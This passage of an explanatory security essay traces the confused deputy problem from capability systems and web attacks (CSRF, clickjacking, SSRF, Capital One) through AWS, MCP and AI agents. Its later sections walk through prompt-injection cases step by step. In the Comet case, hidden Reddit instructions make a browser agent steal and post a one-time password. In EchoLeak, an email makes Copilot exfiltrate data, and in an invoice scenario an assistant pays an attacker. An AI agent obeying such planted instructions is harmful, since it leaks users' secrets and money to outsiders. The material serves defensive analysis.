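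They tested all four sets of rules on ten short programs they had written, five open to attack and five harmless. Some programs don't meet the conditions under which a set of rules guarantees anything.

| Rules | Open to attack: stopped | Harmless: allowed | Harmless: stopped | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Simple provenance tracking | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
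| Full provenance tracking | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The ten programs illustrate the proofs, so the counts don't measure how often real software would have problems. However, full tracking stopped two harmless programs because they let a less trusted location influence a more trusted one, even though no attacker was involved. Real programs do this constantly, and someone would have to endorse it each time. Full tracking also requires more computation while the program runs.

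This result slightly changes the answer to Close. The labels are principals, so provenance tracking is a form of identity checking, but it checks who influenced each part of the request as well as who sent it. In the photo example, the address would have a label showing the printer's influence. The photo manager could use it to write to `job123`, provided the rules let both sites write there, but not to overwrite `photo456`, which the printer has no right to change. Close was right that an ACL check on the sender can't make this distinction, but a system can make it by tracking influence through every step and across all three sites.

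### Who chose the file, and who chose its contents?

Whether capabilities miss three kinds of confused deputy attack depends on the definition of "confused deputy". In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list thread from July, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain this vulnerability. By his definition, a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource that someone else designated.

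That definition excludes the value attack, because the compiler itself chose STAT. Karp had written in March, in the thread that Miller started, that confused deputies have nothing to do with improperly sanitised inputs. Rajani and colleagues give SQL injection as an example of a value attack, but it usually exploits improperly sanitised inputs.

Even on the narrower definition, capabilities don't rule out the problem. Leslie told Karp that a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose one. The client then decides which capability the deputy uses without ever holding it. An agent with a handle for every message in an inbox could work this way.

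Leslie's table also blurs the line between the two definitions. If `flag` determined whether the compiler wrote to STAT or BILL, the customer would choose the file by setting a single true-or-false value. Rajani and colleagues would call that implicit influence, and Karp could reasonably call it designation.

Mark Miller replied that *Capability Myths Demolished* argues, precisely but informally, that a deputy isn't vulnerable if it designates things only with object capabilities. He added that many normal deputies don't meet this condition, but most of them are safe anyway. His own, less demanding rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably not vulnerable if it doesn't engage in rights amplification.

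Rights amplification means combining two things to get access that neither gives alone. A common form uses a sealed box with a capability inside and an unsealer that opens it. Suppose a customer has a sealed box containing a reference to BILL. The customer can't open the box, but passes it to the compiler as the output file. A careless compiler tries all of its unsealers, like the compiler that tries every key in the keys example, and one that it holds for billing work opens the box. The compiler then writes debugging output over the billing records.

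Participants in Karp's earlier thread discussed this danger in January 2020. Christopher Lemmer Webber warned about deputies that search through a bucket of unsealers, and Reid answered that a deputy can hold many unsealers safely if it keeps track of what each one is for. Miller agreed that rights amplification makes confused deputies possible. His rule of thumb rests on experience. He didn't think he and his colleagues had ever come across an accidental case in an object-capability system, but he admitted that they hadn't looked very hard.

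In the July thread, Miller also said that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy", so he prefers to say that a deputy is vulnerable to the attack rather than that it can be confused. The formal definition by Rajani and colleagues supports him, because it compares only the final contents of memory and doesn't consider the deputy's beliefs. Informally, though, they describe the deputy as mistaken about whose authority it is using.

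Designers can use either definition as long as they don't mistake a guarantee about one kind of attack for a guarantee about the other. The email agent's `reply` tool gives the protection Karp has in mind, since a stranger can't choose the recipient. If a stranger's text changes what the agent promises in the reply, Karp wouldn't call the agent a confused deputy, but it is a value attack in Rajani and colleagues' terms.

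## How do cross-site and server-side request forgery work?

On the web, the confused deputy is usually the browser. It sends requests for its user, with the user's logins, but it also sends requests because an open page contains instructions to do so. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, a page from the web-server project behind Close's web-keys, compares the browser with Hardy's compiler for this reason. Neither program can indicate whose wishes a request serves.

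The logins usually take the form of cookies. When a customer logs in to a bank, the bank's server sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the session, and the browser returns it with later requests to the bank. Browsers have traditionally chosen which cookies to attach by where a request is going, regardless of whether the customer clicked a button on the bank's page or opened a page on another site that triggered the request. This makes a cookie a form of ambient authority, which Barth's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2011), a standard for cookies, covers under that name in its security chapter.

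### A bank transfer from another site's page

MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, explains the attack with a bank whose transfer form asks for a recipient and an amount. The attacker builds a page with a copy of the form, already filled in:

```
<form action="https://bank.example/transfer" method="POST">
  <input type="hidden" name="recipient" value="mallory">
  <input type="hidden" name="amount" value="1000">
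</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

When a logged-in customer opens this page, the script submits the form without a click, and the browser attaches the customer's cookie to the request. The bank's server receives the same fields and cookie as it would from the real form, so it pays the attacker. The attack works even though the attacker never learns the cookie and can't read the bank's reply.

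According to MDN, a site is open to cross-site request forgery if its requests change something on the server, if it relies only on cookies to identify the user, and if an attacker can predict the rest of the request. If the bank also accepts transfers through ordinary web addresses, the attacker doesn't need the form. His page can include an image whose address is the transfer request, and the browser sends the request when it tries to load the image.

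In *Web-key*, Close finds the word "forgery" odd because the cookie and the browser are both genuine and the attacker forges nothing. His example is a web-mail service with a page for setting up a forwarding address. A hidden form on another site fills in the attacker's address, and from then on the service sends the attacker a copy of all the victim's incoming mail.

### Clickjacking

In clickjacking, the user does click the victim site's button, but thinks it is something else. The attacker loads the site's page into a transparent frame, a window inside his own page. Underneath, he puts a game that gives the user a reason to click where the button is. The user sees only the game, but the browser delivers the click to the invisible button, which might delete all the user's email or start recording from the webcam.

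Waterken also describes a cruder version without a frame. The attacker keeps the user clicking quickly in a game and, just before a click, sends the whole browser window to the page with the dangerous button. Browser makers could restrict transparent frames, but that wouldn't stop this version, which needs only an ordinary link from one page to another.

In both versions, the attacker misdirects the victim's click so that it loads a page the attacker couldn't have loaded himself, using the victim's login for authorisation.

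### Secrets in the form, and checks on the source

The classic defence against cross-site request forgery is a secret in the form. When the bank's server sends the customer the transfer page, it includes a long random value in a hidden field, known as a CSRF token, and it rejects any transfer without the right value. The attacker's page can't fetch the bank's form and copy the token, because the browser's same-origin policy stops a page from reading responses from other origins. (An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, such as `https://bank.example`.)

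Waterken describes the token as a move from ambient to explicit authority, since the request must now contain something that only a legitimate page could supply. How explicit the authority is depends on what the site's tokens cover. Close's mail service would have a secret used only for the forwarding form. If a site uses the same token for every form in a session, the token shows only that the sender could read the site's pages, and a page that obtains it can submit any of the forms.

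Developers also have to add tokens to every form and every other request that changes something, as Filippo Valsorda (2025) notes in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*. He describes a flaw in a common shortcut, in which the server puts the token in both a cookie and the form and checks that the two match. According to Barth's standard, a server at `foo.example.com` can set a cookie that the browser will then send to `bar.example.com`. An attacker who controls a neglected subdomain can therefore plant a cookie and submit a form with the matching token. Signing the tokens isn't enough, because the attacker can get a correctly signed pair by logging in to his own account. The signature has to tie the token to the victim's account or session.

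Tokens do nothing against clickjacking. The invisible page is the bank's real page, so its form contains the real token.

The other defences filter requests by source and add no authority to them. Browsers send an `Origin` header with the request's origin, and the server can refuse requests from other origins. This check can be difficult because a server behind other machines may not know its own public address to compare with the header. Browsers therefore introduced a second header, `Sec-Fetch-Site`, which indicates whether the request came from the same origin, a related host on the same site, another site, or directly from the user, for example through a bookmark. All major browsers have sent it since 2023.

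A server can also require a header that an ordinary form can't produce, such as MDN's example, `X-MY-BANK-ANTI-CSRF` with the value 1. The value doesn't need to be secret, because browsers don't let a page send custom headers to another origin unless that origin allows it.

The SameSite attribute controls whether the browser sends a cookie with requests caused by another site. The browser never sends a `Strict` cookie with these requests. This is inconvenient, because a customer who follows a link to the bank from an email service arrives logged out. The browser does send a `Lax` cookie when the whole window moves to a new page through a request that shouldn't change anything, such as when the user follows a link. `Lax` therefore stops the hidden bank form, and it stops clickjacking with a transparent frame because the framed page loads without the login. It doesn't stop the version of the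 attack that redirects the whole window.

MDN recommends SameSite only in addition to another defence. SameSite restricts only requests that come from other sites, so it doesn't stop a forged request from a company's old marketing blog to an admin panel on the same site. According to Valsorda, attempts to make `Lax` the default for all cookies mostly failed because they broke too many sites, especially those that let people log in through another service.

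Current advice has moved towards the headers. MDN lists tokens, `Sec-Fetch-Site` checks and custom headers as the three main defences. Version 1.25 of the Go programming language includes a check based mainly on `Sec-Fetch-Site`, and Lock, in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers*, says Microsoft's .NET 11 will use these headers too. In a December 2025 forum exchange, owenthejumper complained that OWASP, a non-profit whose security guidance many companies follow, treated the header as a secondary measure. In reply, miguelgrinberg said that this had been a mistake and that OWASP's guide now listed the header as a full alternative to tokens.

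Filtering requests by source is sensible for a bank that wants to reject forms from strangers' pages, but it would still allow the harmful copy request in Close's photo example.

### A link that carries its own permission

Close's web-key puts the secret in the address itself:

```
https://www.example.com/app/#mhbqcmmva5ja3
```

The 13 characters at the end of the address encode 64 random bits and stand for one permission, such as reading one email folder. The server needs no cookie, because anyone who presents the address may use that permission. An attacker can't write a form that sets up mail forwarding, or put the page in a transparent frame, because he doesn't know the address. Close estimates that if a server has issued fewer than a million keys and can answer a thousand requests a second, an attacker would have to keep it fully occupied for 292 years to have a 50% chance of guessing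 one.

With web-keys, a user can let a friend update one address book entry by sending them a link, without setting up an account or sharing a password.

The drawback is that anyone who sees the link can use it, and links turn up in many places. When a user followed a link, browsers of the time sent the new site the address of the previous page in a header called `Referer`. Following a link in a private email could therefore reveal the email's own address to a stranger. Close avoided this by placing the key after the `#` sign, because browsers omit that part of the address from the header. They also omit it from the request for the page, so a script on the page has to read the key and send it to the server in a second request.

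Web-keys can still leak through bookmarks, server logs, browser history or someone looking at the screen. Close replies that operators can clean their logs and users can encrypt their bookmarks, and that a leaked web-key exposes one resource, while a leaked password exposes a whole account. That comparison is fair for a link to one folder. But Close also expects a typical application to have one top-level link that the user bookmarks and that leads to everything else, and leaking that link is about as bad as leaking the password. For people who worry about onlookers, he suggests a normal login page that provides the web-keys after the user signs in, but this brings back the password he wanted to remove.

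### When the server makes the request

A client's network address, like a cookie, can be a form of ambient authority on the web. Close mentions that some sites treat the address as "a kind of password" and give more access to machines behind a company's firewall. A server inside the firewall then has authority simply because of where it is.

Many servers fetch addresses that outsiders supply. For example, a chat service may load a posted link to show a preview. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the outsider supplies an address that only the server can reach, such as an internal administration page. The server fetches it using its own network access and may return the result to the outsider.

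In a message to the World Wide Web Consortium's mailing list, Close (2010) described much the same attack on a client that copies files for a storage service. The client asks the service where the source file is. A dishonest service answers with the address of something the client can read but the service can't, so the client reads it and uploads the contents to the service. Close had been calling such attacks "CSRF" because some people found that easier to understand than "confused deputy".

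A server that defends itself by refusing internal addresses has the same problem the compiler had with file names. An attacker can register an innocent-looking domain name and point it at an internal machine, or change where the name points after the server has checked it.

### Capital One

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data about roughly 100 million people who had applied for credit cards from Capital One, a bank that rented servers and storage from Amazon. The FBI agent on the case, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes a file with three commands that Capital One tested and found to work:

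1. The first obtained security credentials for an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role". (WAF stands for web application firewall, software that filters traffic to a website.)
2. The second used that account to list the bank's storage folders, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied the contents of every folder that the account had permission to read.

The first command worked because a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach a server and run there. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) says Thompson wrote scanners to find servers with this fault and took data from more than 30 organisations. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden asking for an investigation of Amazon, called the technique server-side request forgery.

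According to the usual reconstruction, the credentials came from Amazon's metadata service. Each rented server can request temporary credentials from this service at a fixed internal address, so programmers don't have to store passwords in their code. In 2019 the service responded to any simple request from the server it belonged to. Thompson couldn't reach it from her home in Seattle, but the misconfigured server could, and it forwarded her request and returned the response.

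Only this first step was a confused deputy attack, because Thompson then used the stolen credentials herself. According to the indictment, she "implicitly represented" that her commands to copy data came from users with permission to send them.

In a reply quoted by PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*, Amazon played down the first step, SSRF, as one of many and said it "could have been substituted for a number of other methods". The senators had already written, in a letter reported by CIO Dive, that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against SSRF and Amazon did not. Both points have some merit. Capital One told the FBI that the firewall's account did not normally list storage folders, so the bank had given it a permission it apparently didn't need. Any other way of stealing the account's credentials would have worked as well. But Amazon had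 also built a service that gave out credentials based on network position alone.

In November 2019 Amazon introduced a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to send a `PUT` request with a special header to get a session token, and then include the token in its request for credentials. Many SSRF flaws let an attacker choose only the address of a request, so the attacker can't get a token. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has a header that forwarding servers commonly add.

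Like the bank's custom header, the token shows that the sender can compose a particular kind of request, not who wanted the credentials. An attacker who can choose the method and headers, or run code on the server, can request a token too. Whether the token would have stopped Thompson depends on what the misconfigured server added to the requests it forwarded. Amazon also left the old version available, so customers had to turn it off. It later announced that new server types released from mid-2024 would require tokens by default.

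A jury convicted Thompson in 2022. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025) vacated her sentence after prosecutors appealed it as too lenient, but CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that the trial judge then imposed the same sentence of time served, five years of supervised release and $40.7 million in restitution.

### A browser agent in the user's session

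Some browsers now include an agent that can read pages, follow links and fill in forms for the user. In July 2025 two employees of Brave, a company that makes a browser, found that they could take over a user's account through Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration that starts with a comment on the discussion site Reddit, where they hid instructions behind a spoiler tag. The user opened the page and clicked the button for a summary. The agent then followed the hidden instructions:

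1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It went to `perplexity.ai.` with a dot at the end, which the browser treats as a different domain, so the existing login didn't apply. It asked to log in with the email address, and Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

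Anyone who read the reply in time could log in as the user, who had done nothing after clicking the summary button.

Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy and cross-origin resource sharing "effectively useless" here. The policy stops a script on the Reddit page from reading Gmail, but the agent reads both pages and carries text from one to the other. The defences against request forgery are no more useful if an agent operates the browser as a user would. If the comment had asked for a bank transfer, the agent would have opened the bank's real page and received a form with the correct token. When it submitted the form, `Origin` would have been the bank's, `Sec-Fetch-Site` would have been `same-origin`, and the browser would have sent even `Strict` cookies. All of this would have been accurate, but it would not have shown the bank that a stranger on Reddit had chosen the recipient.

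Explicit secrets don't help either if the agent can read them. The agent published the one-time password, which was such a secret, and it could publish a web-key too.

Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and that Brave had reported it again. The post records no later fix. Brave was building a competing agent at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison, but it published the steps in detail. Its follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reports more vulnerabilities in Comet and other AI browsers and calls the problem systemic.

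Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser ask the user immediately before an agent sends an email or does anything else sensitive. They also want the browser to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, since an agent that summarises a Reddit page doesn't need to open the user's inbox. Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

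## How do cloud services avoid being turned against another customer?

Cloud providers keep their customers' accounts apart, but customers let outside services into those accounts. A company that uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) might hire another firm to monitor its spending. That firm works for many customers and has access to all of their accounts, so it is a deputy. One customer could get the firm to use access that another customer granted.

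### A vendor with many customers

AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a page of the company's documentation, explains the attack with a fictional vendor, Example Corp. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that somebody outside the account can temporarily take on. The role's trust policy specifies who may do this. The simplest version names Example Corp's AWS account:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
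  "Principal": { "AWS": "<Example Corp's account>" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole" }
```

The customer gives Example Corp the role's identifier, which contains the customer's account number and the role's name. When Example Corp needs to look at the account, it sends AWS an `AssumeRole` request with this identifier and gets temporary credentials.

Now a second customer signs up and, when Example Corp asks for a role identifier, enters the first customer's, which is not secret and may be easy to guess. Example Corp sends the request as usual. Because the request comes from Example Corp, which the first customer trusts, AWS issues the credentials. Example Corp then does the second customer's work in the first customer's account. The role identifier plays the same part in this attack as (SYSX)BILL did at Tymshare.

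AWS's remedy is the external ID, a value that Example Corp assigns to each customer. The first customer adds it to the trust policy as a condition:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "<Example Corp's account>" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "12345" } } }
```

Whenever Example Corp requests a role, it includes the ID of the customer it is working for. If the second customer, whose ID is 67890, enters the first customer's role, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS refuses the request.

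Example Corp has to assign the IDs itself. If customers could choose them, the second customer could enter 12345 along with the stolen role identifier, and Example Corp would send both.

The ID doesn't have to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help the attacker. He can't send requests from Example Corp's account, and Example Corp will send 67890 for him even if he knows another customer's ID. AWS (2025) is slightly inconsistent about this. On its page about third-party access, it tells customers to use an identifier that only they and the vendor know, but later says that the ID isn't meant to be secret and that anyone with permission to view the role can see it. Panther, a security vendor, says external IDs only need to be unique. That is right as long as the vendor controls which ID it sends. If it doesn't, an ID that is hard to guess gives some protection.

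An external ID is therefore quite different from Close's web-key, which gives access to anyone who has it. The vendor uses the external ID to tell AWS which customer it is acting for, and AWS has to trust the vendor to name the right one. A vendor could get a similar result by running a separate AWS account for each customer, since the account named in the trust policy would then identify the customer.

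Just over half of the vendors in one study mishandled the external ID. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020) reports the study, in which a security company examined 90 vendors. According to FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*, which quotes the results and describes the products as cloud security products, 37% of the vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% handled it correctly in the user interface but didn't properly validate it on their servers, so an attacker could presumably have changed the value on its way there. The figures are six years old and exclude vendors that asked customers for permanent access keys instead of roles, so they aren't a good guide to current practice.

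Customers can also mistakenly leave the condition out of the trust policy. They may not notice, because the role still works for Example Corp. AWS therefore advises vendors to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and to refuse to store a role that they can take on without it.

### When the deputy belongs to the cloud provider

AWS's own services can be deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, can write its logs to a bucket (a storage folder) in a different account. To allow this, the bucket's owner adds CloudTrail to the bucket's policy.

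But all AWS customers share the CloudTrail service. A stranger who knows the bucket's name can configure CloudTrail in his own account to send logs there. The bucket's policy checks which service is making the request, not who configured it, so AWS accepts the stranger's logs.

To prevent this, AWS services include information about the account and resource they are acting for, and the bucket's owner can check it:

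```
"Condition": { "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333" } }
```

With this condition, CloudTrail can write to the bucket only when it acts for account 111122223333. The narrower `aws:SourceArn` condition can limit access to one resource, such as a single set of CloudTrail logs. A resource's identifier normally contains its account number, so AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention*, a page about its service for adding and removing servers, says there is no need to check both. Companies with many accounts can use two further conditions, which check for an organisation or part of one.

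A company can also set a rule for all of its buckets at once. AWS gives an example of a rule that blocks AWS services from the company's buckets when the services act for an account outside the company. The rule applies only if the request includes a source account, so that it doesn't break integrations that don't use one. AWS tells customers to check each service's documentation for the conditions it supports.

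### The AppSync flaw

Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes a case where a check inside the service failed. AppSync helps developers build APIs for querying data, which it fetches from other AWS services using a role the developer supplies. The usual trust policy let AppSync assume that role regardless of whom it was acting for.

When a developer supplied a role, AppSync checked that it belonged to the developer's account and returned an error if it didn't. The request identified the role in a field called `serviceRoleArn`. Datadog's researchers found that AppSync also accepted the field name with different capitalisation, but didn't run the check on it. By writing `servicerolearn` instead, they got AppSync to accept a role from another account.

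They illustrated the attack with an imaginary company, EventPlanners, that stores its clients' meetings in a database:

1. The attacker tricks an employee into giving him access to internal documents. They don't let him into the database, but they contain the identifier of the role that AppSync uses to read it.
2. He sets up AppSync in his own AWS account and supplies EventPlanners' role under the misspelt field name.
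3. He asks AppSync for everything in the database. AppSync takes on the role and sends him the data.

EventPlanners would have had trouble noticing, because its logs would show AppSync using the role as it did every day.

Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it five days later. AWS (2022) says it checked logs going back to the launch of AppSync and found that only accounts owned by the researcher were involved. Outsiders can't verify that, since AWS holds the logs.

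AppSync's rule was right, but its check failed. A source-account condition in EventPlanners' trust policy would have added a second check outside AppSync. The spelling of a field wouldn't have affected that check, as long as AppSync correctly reported the attacker's account as the source.

Cognito, an AWS service that handles logins, also refused roles from other accounts when a developer configured it. But an older login method let the caller name a role directly in the last step. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs used this method to take on a role in another account whose trust policy was misconfigured.

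The self-published *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, by senyuuri, groups Microsoft's Logic Apps with Amazon's AppSync as services that many customers trust but that may not properly check which customer they are acting for. This is weak evidence for comparing how well Amazon and Microsoft prevent the attack.

### A proxy with one identity

AI agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP client in the agent's application calls the tools that an MCP server offers. For remote servers, the protocol builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The user approves the application in a browser, which passes the application a short-lived code to exchange for an access token.

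The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack on MCP servers that act as proxies for another company's service. For example, a proxy might let agents use an online document service. The proxy would use the same client ID with that service for every application that connects through it.

1. A user connects a legitimate application. The document service asks whether the proxy may have access. The user agrees, and the service stores a cookie in the browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
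2. An attacker registers his own application with the proxy and gives a web address he controls as the place to send its codes.
3. He sends the user a link that asks for access for his application.
4. The user clicks the link. The document service sees the proxy's client ID and the cookie, skips the question, and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for a token to the document service. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
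6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an access token, and can now use the document service through the proxy as the user.

The cookie records that the user approved the proxy, but not which application the user was connecting at the time. The proxy's client ID represents every application the proxy serves, just as Example Corp's account in the first trust policy represents all of its customers.

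The proxy can prevent this by asking for the user's consent itself before it sends the user to the document service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, requires such a proxy to get consent for each application that registers in this way. According to the security guidance, the proxy's consent page must show the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The page also needs protection against request forgery and clickjacking, which an attacker could otherwise use to make the user's browser approve the attacker's application.

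The proxy uses a random value, stored in a cookie, to recognise the user who returns from the document service. If it sets this cookie before the user has approved the application, an attacker can craft a request that bypasses the consent page.

In step 2, the attacker used dynamic client registration, which lets any application register itself automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) criticises this for creating large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. The new specification deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for compatibility, and proxies that support it can still be vulnerable to the attack.

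Its replacement has an application publish a description of itself at a web address, which serves as its client ID. This proves who controls the address, but many agent applications run on the user's computer and receive their codes there. A malicious program on the same computer can give a well-known application's address as its ID and wait for the code, while the consent page shows the user the well-known application's name.

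### Tokens for one server

An agent may connect to several MCP servers, some run by strangers. If a malicious server receives a token that also works at the user's calendar server, it can use the token there.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) therefore requires clients to specify which server they want a token for. For a server at `https://mcp.example.com`, the client adds this to its request:

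```
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com
```

The authorization server, which issues the tokens, can then record the MCP server as the token's audience. MCP servers must reject tokens meant for any other service. Since its June 2025 revision, the protocol has required clients to send the parameter so that malicious servers can't obtain tokens for other services. The binding works only if the authorization server supports it, but clients must send the parameter either way.

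The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token not meant for it and forwards it to another service. The other service might treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, and its logs might show the wrong party as the source of the request. Someone with a stolen token could also use the MCP server to extract data. An MCP server that calls another service must get a separate token for that service.

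The drawback of this rule is that the MCP server has to hold its own tokens for the other service, often for many users, and pick the right one for each request. That makes it a deputy, and if it mixes up two users' tokens, one user's request runs with the other's authority. The rule is still sensible, because if several services accept the same token, any one of them could use it to access the others.

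Measurements of how well servers follow these rules are incomplete. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can omit it and still follow the specification.

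Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They found a flaw in dynamic client registration in 96.6% of them. The percentage may overstate the danger, because one of the two flaws in this category is accepting any return address from an anonymous application. That is close to what open registration is for, and an attacker still has to get a user to complete the login. The researchers also chose only servers that support dynamic registration, so the percentage doesn't apply to other servers.

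Of the 119 MCP servers, 81 also acted as clients of another service, as the proxy does. But the study's nine types of flaw don't include token passthrough or missing audience checks. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says the `resource` parameter and audience checks are "still widely omitted", but this is its impression rather than a count.

### The right customer and the wrong action

All of these measures identify the customer, application or server that a request belongs to. They don't establish what the request is for.

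OAuth's scopes come closest. A scope is a permission such as `files:read`, and a token lists its scopes. If an agent whose token has only `files:read` tries to change a file, the server can refuse and reply that `files:write` is required. The client then requests a new token, which the user may have to approve.

But `files:write` doesn't specify which file the agent should change or why. Scopes also tend to accumulate because, under the specification, clients should request their earlier scopes along with the new one to keep permissions they need for other operations. If the server doesn't initially specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. Over a long session, an agent can therefore end up with a token that allows much more than its current task requires. By contrast, the PORTICO monitor cancels a coding agent's handles when its tests pass.

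The Model Context Protocol's treatment of handles has a similar limit. An MCP server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the agent a handle for it. Under the protocol's guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should tie each handle to a user. If a server does this, a stranger who learns the handle can't use it himself, but he can still try to get the user's agent to use it for him.

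The same gap would appear if Example Corp used an agent that can read customers' logs and shut down unneeded servers. Web servers often log the addresses that visitors request, so a stranger could put text into the first customer's logs by visiting its website. Suppose the stranger adds an instruction to shut down the customer's main database server, and the agent follows it. Example Corp is working for the first customer, so it correctly sends 12345. AWS issues the credentials, and the role allows the shutdown.

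Stopping this would require a check on the particular server the agent is trying to shut down. The external ID also identifies only the customer company, so it can't show which employee asked for the work if several share the agent.

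## Is prompt injection a confused deputy attack?

Prompt injection often leads to a confused deputy attack, but each can happen without the other. The distinction matters for defence because filtering out malicious instructions doesn't stop the same things as limiting what an agent can do.

### An invoice with a different bank account

A small company lets an AI assistant use its mailbox and its bank account. The software around the model holds a token for the bank and offers the model this tool:

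```
pay(account, amount):
    bank.transfer(COMPANY_TOKEN, account, amount)
```

The owner asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from Northgate, a paper supplier. Northgate's account is `N-1`, but an attacker has sent an invoice in Northgate's name that gives his own account, `M-9`. The assistant reads the invoice and calls `pay("M-9", 4800)`. The bank receives a valid token and a well-formed request, so it sends the attacker £4,800.

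| | Compiler at Tymshare | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Authority the attacker lacks | Writing files in SYSX | Paying from the company's account |
| Designation | The file name (SYSX)BILL | The account number `M-9` |
| Whose authority the deputy used | Tymshare's | The company's |
| Party served | The customer | The attacker |

The model serves two masters, as Hardy's compiler did. One is the owner, and the other is whoever wrote the invoice, who has no rights at the bank. The tool gives the model no way to indicate which of them supplied an account number.

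The customer at Tymshare ran the compiler himself, but this attacker only supplies a detail needed for a task that the owner gave the assistant. The dishonest printer in Close's photo example was in the same position, since the photo manager requested an address from it and used the one it returned.

An agent can exceed its authority without outside direction, for example by paying a bill nobody asked it to pay. This differs from a confused deputy attack because no attacker chose the target.

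### An attack without an instruction

The invoice doesn't have to contain any instructions. It can simply show `M-9` where invoices normally show bank details. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which also works on human bookkeepers. It isn't prompt injection as defined here, because the assistant does what the owner asked.

It becomes prompt injection if the attacker adds a sentence telling the assistant to ignore the account on file and use the new one, but the money goes to `M-9` with or without that sentence.

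A perfect filter would remove the added sentence but leave the account number, because the assistant needs an account number to pay an invoice. The confused deputy analysis covers both versions, because in each the company's authority is real and an outsider chose where the money went. The missing check is whether the company has accepted `M-9` as Northgate's account, which doesn't depend on the invoice's wording.

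*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) takes the same approach. It assumes that an attacker can get a model to request a harmful action and examines how the surrounding software handles the request. If the software accepts any well-formed account number, the model, which the paper calls an "untrusted parser", makes the decision. A check that blocks a harmful payment works regardless of why the model requested it, even if someone tampered with the model during training so that a trigger phrase produces the request.

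### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack:

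1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets the email through because it reads like instructions to the employee and never mentions an AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about taking leave. Copilot searches for relevant material and finds the email, which the attacker has filled with headings on common workplace topics.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has in front of it and puts that information in the address of an image in its answer.
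4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the information goes to the attacker's server.

The employee never has to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft had two more safeguards. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in some less common ways. The Copilot page also allowed the browser to load images only from approved servers. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so the researchers sent the request through Teams.

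Copilot, Teams and the browser therefore all acted as deputies. Teams fetched a URL for an outsider, as servers do in server-side request forgery, and the browser loaded an image automatically, as browsers do in some cross-site attacks. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a chain of bypasses. A stronger safeguard at one of the later steps might have stopped the data from leaking, even with the model fully under the attacker's influence.

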